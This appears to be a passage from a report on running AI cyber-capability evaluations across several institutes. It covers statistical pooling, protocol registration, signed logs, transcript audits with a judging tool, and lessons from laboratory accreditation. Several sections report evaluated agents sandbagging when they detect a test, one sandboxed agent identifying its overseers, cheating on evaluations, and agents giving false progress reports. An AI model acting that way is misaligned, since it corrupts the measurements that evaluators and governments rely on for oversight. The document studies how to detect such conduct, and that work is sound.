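Using the log-odds on the left-hand side keeps the predicted success rates between 0 and 1. The site effects come from a distribution centred on zero, and the software estimates the spread of that distribution. The published analysis of the 2025 joint exercise used HiBayES without a site term, but adding one would be easy because Luettgau and colleagues designed the framework to estimate the effects of testing conditions such as the agent scaffold.

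The main advantage is partial pooling, which moves each site's estimate towards the common rate, and moves it further when the site has less data. In the example above, 0.46 would move only to about 0.45 and 0.30 only to about 0.31, because the differences between the sites are much larger than the noise. If a fourth site reported 0.60 after only a few attempts, with a standard error of 0.10, its estimate would move to roughly 0.45.

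The framework also stops the site with the most attempts from dominating the result. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and it got 47% and 84% right. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put overall performance halfway between the two scores. Similarly, a site in the three-site example that ran nine times as many attempts as the others would get only about 13% more weight than each of them, because the extra attempts reduce its sampling noise but not its site effect.

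Agents often pass a task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues saw this when they ran ten attempts per task on GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. A Beta-Binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, explained the results better than a simpler one. Seah and colleagues chose the same type of model for the joint exercise after comparing several. Partners could make a similar comparison to check for site effects, by fitting a model with and without a site term and estimating which version would predict new results better. They could also add a term that lets the site effect vary between tasks, because a network fault, for example, would mainly affect tasks that need the network.

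Partners should think carefully before copying two settings. The first is the prior for the spread between domains. In one of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues give this prior a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which assumes that the spread is small. The three sites above have a spread of about 0.33 in log-odds. Partners who used the same prior for site effects would be assuming that a spread this large had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. With only three sites, the prior would pull the estimated spread down and make the sites look more alike than they are.

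The other is the rule for deciding that two results are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues accept equivalence when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide because there is little data. A site with 3 successes in 10 attempts would count as equivalent to a site with 500 in 1,000, even though 10 attempts are too few to show whether the sites agree. It would be safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the sites and check whether all of it falls within a margin the partners agreed beforehand.

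### Why 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 do not conflict

Attempts on large ranges are expensive, so evaluators often run only ten. Suppose two sites test the same model on the same range, and one reports 3 successes in 10 attempts while the other reports 6. The model appears to have done twice as well at the second site.

Fisher's exact test shows that this evidence is weak. The two sites had 9 successes in 20 attempts altogether. If someone divided those attempts at random into two groups of ten, the groups' success counts would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The second site would have needed 9 successes in its ten attempts for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

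The results don't show that the sites agree, either. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the first site to 60 in favour of the second. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, each site would need about 42 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $168 per attempt, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range, 42 attempts would cost each site about $7,000.

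Statisticians disagree about how to handle such small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that does not report any statistics for samples smaller than 15. Luettgau and colleagues say HiBayES gives reliable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This is plausible when the framework can use results from other tasks or models. If the partners have only 20 runs on one range, though, the estimate will depend heavily on the prior. They should then report the raw counts and the interval, and say that they can't tell whether the sites differ.

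### How a partner's result can be wrong

Agreement between sites is useful only if each site ran the test properly and reported its results honestly. The table below lists a proposed check for each of the main problems.

| Problem | Likely effect on the score | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Error, such as a missing file | Usually too low | Hidden known-answer tasks and a transcript audit |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Blind repeat runs at a second site |
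| Selective reporting | Whichever way suits the partner | A protocol registered in advance, and signed logs |
| Leaked tasks | Too high | A transcript audit and a repeat on new tasks |
| Substituted model | Either way | Hidden known-answer tasks and attestation |
| A model that behaves differently when it detects a test | Usually too low | Repeat runs with fewer clues, and a transcript audit |

Evaluators already review transcripts in cyber tests, but no published cyber evaluation appears to have combined all of these checks across several organisations.

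To register a protocol, the partners give the coordinator a dated copy before the first run. It should include the settings, the scoring rules, the statistical analysis, the limits that trigger an investigation, and the rule for when a site stops testing. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough, which can save a lot of money. But the partners should fix the stopping rule in advance, because a site that decides for itself when to stop could keep testing until it gets a favourable result by chance.

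Signed logs show whether a site followed the protocol. The coordinator issues a number for each run before it starts, and the site signs an entry when the run begins and another when it ends. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can delete an entry without breaking the chain. Without such a log, a site could run the whole test five times and report only its best score, which would overstate the result by about 0.035 on average if the standard error is 0.03. The log can't reveal runs that a site carried out secretly on other machines, but the developer of a closed model could look for them by comparing the requests it received with the log.

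A site may develop a fault after passing its admission checks. To catch this, the coordinator can mix known-answer tasks into the normal queue without telling the site which ones they are. If the model normally solves these tasks 95% of the time, the chance of 16 or fewer successes in 20 attempts is less than 2%. If a fault blocked 30% of attempts, that chance would rise to about 94%. The tasks need to resemble the rest of the test, or the site may recognise them and take extra care.

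Known-answer tasks can also expose a substituted model, particularly if the coordinator looks at behaviour as well as scores. In the joint exercise, Model F called a nonexistent tool in 33% of attempts, compared with 2% for Model E. If a site claimed to have tested Model F but its transcripts contained almost no such calls, the coordinator would have reason to question whether the site had run Model F. This check would not catch a similar model, such as a slightly older checkpoint. To detect that, the partners would need hardware attestation.

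For a blind repeat, the coordinator chooses a sample of tasks and asks a second site to run them with the same settings, without telling it the first site's scores. If the second site knew the scores, it might stop looking for faults once its results matched. Sites that all follow the same weak protocol will agree with one another and still underestimate the model. If the partners suspect weak elicitation, the second site can therefore do a separate round afterwards, in which it may improve the prompts and scaffold and use a larger budget.

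The hardest problem to check for is a model recognising that it is being tested. Such a model might deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging, or just behave more cautiously. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. In a federated evaluation, a model with this ability could tell the sites apart and behave differently at each. The coordinator would then see a site effect caused by the model's reaction to the site rather than by a fault in the equipment.

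Partners can remove names from machines and files, then compare runs that contain different clues. They can also search transcripts for reasoning about who is running the test, although such reasoning may not appear in them. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but no agreed standard appears to exist yet. A low score from a model that detects it is being tested is therefore weaker evidence that the model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

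### How many transcripts to read

Scores leave out much of what happened during an evaluation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar success rates may have different safety properties, because one may be more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading transcripts is the most direct way to find such problems, but few partners can read them all.

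A random sample is enough to find common faults. If 5% of transcripts are faulty, the chance that *n* random ones are all sound is 0.95 to the power of *n*. For 59 transcripts this is just under 5%, so a reviewer who reads 59 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty transcript. Rarer faults need much larger samples:

| Share of transcripts that are faulty | Number to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
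|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who notices only 80% of them would need to read 74 transcripts to detect a 5% fault rate. If the reviewer finds no faults in 59 transcripts, the partners can conclude that the fault rate is probably below 5%, but not that it is zero.

The sample should be large enough at each site. A total of 59 transcripts split across three sites gives about 20 from each. If a problem affects 5% of the transcripts at only one site, the chance of catching it falls to about 64%. Partners who want a 95% chance of catching such a problem at any given site need to read 59 transcripts from each, or 177 in total.

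The site should send the coordinator hashes of all its transcripts before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, the site could edit the sampled transcripts before handing them over. The coordinator could then pick the sample using a public random number drawn after the hashes arrive, so that neither side can influence the choice.

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs behind Anthropic's first three incidents, a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts. To find rare but serious problems, partners need to search every transcript automatically.

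### Reading long transcripts with Transect

CAISI found that it couldn't feasibly review all its transcripts by hand, so it had language models search them for cheating. This adds a source of error, because the result depends on which model judges the transcripts and what instructions it gets. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from AISI meant to make such reviews easier to check.

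Transect starts with a finished transcript and a settings file that describes the type of test and defines the behaviours to look for. It numbers the agent's outputs in order, so that all its findings refer to the same timeline. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use or the points where the scaffold condensed the agent's history. Judged scanners use language models to label what the agent was doing. The software stores the results in tables and produces a report that lets a reviewer trace any label to the part of the transcript it came from.

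The user can have one model label the transcript once or several times, or use several models. In the published example, the agent had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper. It generated almost 13 million tokens, and the 79 sub-agents it launched did 89% of the work. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. Only two outputs received the label "Hypothesising", which suggests the agent spent little time developing new ideas. Pilditch and colleagues warn that the scanner may have missed some of this activity because it gave each output only one main label.

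They also stress that consistent labels are not necessarily correct. Checking whether they are correct requires comparing them with labels from human experts, which the example didn't include. Like the judge, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the two could have shared blind spots. For a federated evaluation, it would be better to use judges from several developers and have people label a sample independently. AISI has published statistical models that estimate the reliability of automatic graders while analysing the test results.

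Transect would suit a cyber evaluation in several ways, although the published example isn't a cyber evaluation. Every site could use the same settings file and judges, and the coordinator could compare the resulting tables. Some useful comparisons don't need a judge. For example, Seah and colleagues found that the agent repeated exactly the same action at least three times in a row in 28.9% of Model E's attempts and 12.4% of Model F's. If one site found a much higher rate than another for the same model, the environment at that site might not be responding properly, even if the two sites' scores matched.

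In the published example, a custom scanner traced which sub-agents had read files that others had written. A similar scanner could help find cases like AISI's July incident, where one agent left material that later agents used. But such a trace can be very incomplete. In the example, the likely purpose of 558 of the 922 recorded exchanges remained unclear.

Using a judge can also leak secret tasks. A judge that runs on a developer's servers receives the whole transcript, and Transect's stored results contain the text that the judges read. Sites with secret tasks should run an open-weight judge on their own machines and remove that text before they share the tables.

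Automatic flags also need human review. Suppose 1% of 1,200 transcripts are faulty, and a scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag about 70 transcripts, of which only 11 are faulty. A person can read 70, but excluding them all automatically would discard about 59 sound transcripts. Some labels are too common to help much in finding invalid runs. Seah and colleagues found that agents had given false or unjustified information in about 95% of failed attempts and 48% of successful ones.

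Partners should register the judges and their instructions along with the rest of the protocol, because someone who tries enough versions of them will eventually get the answer they want. NIST has called for evaluators to develop and standardise methods of finding and preventing cheating. Until they do, partners will need to agree on their own definition of cheating for each test.

### How laboratories come to accept each other's results

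These checks take time, and a government can't repeat them for every result it receives from abroad. Measurement laboratories have a similar problem and have built trust in stages.

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same item, such as a metal block or a sample of contaminated water, to many laboratories. Each laboratory measures it without seeing the others' results and reports a value with an uncertainty. The organiser compares the results with a reference value, and any laboratory whose result is too far from it has to find out why.

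To accredit a laboratory, assessors from a national accreditation body visit it and check its staff, equipment, methods and records against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation applies only to particular kinds of measurement, so a laboratory accredited to test water can't cite that accreditation for its work on steel. The accreditation bodies also review one another. This makes mutual recognition possible, because a country that trusts a foreign accreditation body can accept results from the laboratories that body has approved.

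The Common Criteria apply the same approach to security products, such as firewalls and smart cards. An approved laboratory examines the product against published requirements, and a national certification body supervises the work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise these certificates. Only some of them issue certificates themselves, and their certification bodies assess one another.

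Since 2014, this recognition has generally covered only fairly basic levels of examination, unless the product was tested against requirements that the countries had developed together. Countries can also make exceptions for national security. AI evaluation will probably follow the same pattern, and governments may agree to accept each other's results on standard capture-the-flag tasks long before they accept another country's finding on whether a model could attack their power grid.

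### Comparing two sites with an En score

Laboratories often use the En score to judge a proficiency test. It divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

En = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their 95% uncertainties, which are about twice the standard errors. A score of 1 or less means the results agree within their stated uncertainties.

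Two of the sites in the earlier example reported 0.46 and 0.34, each with a 95% uncertainty of 0.06. Their En score is 0.12 ÷ 0.085, or 1.41, so their results disagree. The sites that reported 0.34 and 0.30 have a score of 0.47, so their results agree.

The score has two weaknesses. First, a site can pass by overstating its uncertainty. If both sites had stated an uncertainty of 0.12, their score would have been 0.71. The partners should therefore set a maximum uncertainty for each test. Second, chance failures become likely when there are many comparisons. Ten sites make 45 pairs, and about two would fail even if every site were working perfectly. With that many sites, comparing each one with a common reference value would be better.

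### Where the comparison with laboratories fails

Nobody knows the reference value for a cyber test. A national laboratory can measure the length of a metal block more accurately than any of the participants can, but no laboratory can do the same for a model's true success rate. The partners can use the average of all the sites as the reference. If every site has the same broken task, however, the average will be wrong and all the sites will pass.

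Sites also tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, because they usually fail to bring out everything it can do. A laboratory measuring a length, by contrast, is about as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. If nine sites report 0.30 and a tenth reports 0.46 without cheating or leaked tasks, the tenth may be closest to the truth, but an ordinary proficiency test would mark it as a failure. The coordinator should therefore investigate high scores as possible improvements in method as well as possible mistakes.

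A metal block also stays the same for years, but developers replace their models within months and can change a closed model's safeguards within weeks. Partners could use a fixed open-weight model for their proficiency tests, but it would soon be much weaker than the latest models, and a site that can test it properly may still be unable to run a stronger model on a difficult range. The partners would have to replace the reference model regularly and run the old and new ones side by side to keep the results comparable.

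Accreditation usually takes months, which is too long for a decision about a model due for release in 30 days. Partners could therefore approve a site and its procedures for certain kinds of test before any particular model arrives, rather than accredit each result. The approval could last six months and depend on the site taking part in regular proficiency tests.

Existing agreements between institutes could be a starting point. According to AISI, the UK and US institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly, and they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together later that year. In May 2026, AISI also announced an agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on evaluation best practices. Neither agreement appears to commit one country to accept the other's results.

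As a practical next step, three or four institutes could run the same 40 tasks on the same open-weight model and submit their scores before seeing anyone else's. They could then publish the En scores and the causes of any disagreement. An institute that did well in several rounds could ask its partners to accept its results on that type of task without repeating the tests, provided it kept its logs and transcripts available for audit.
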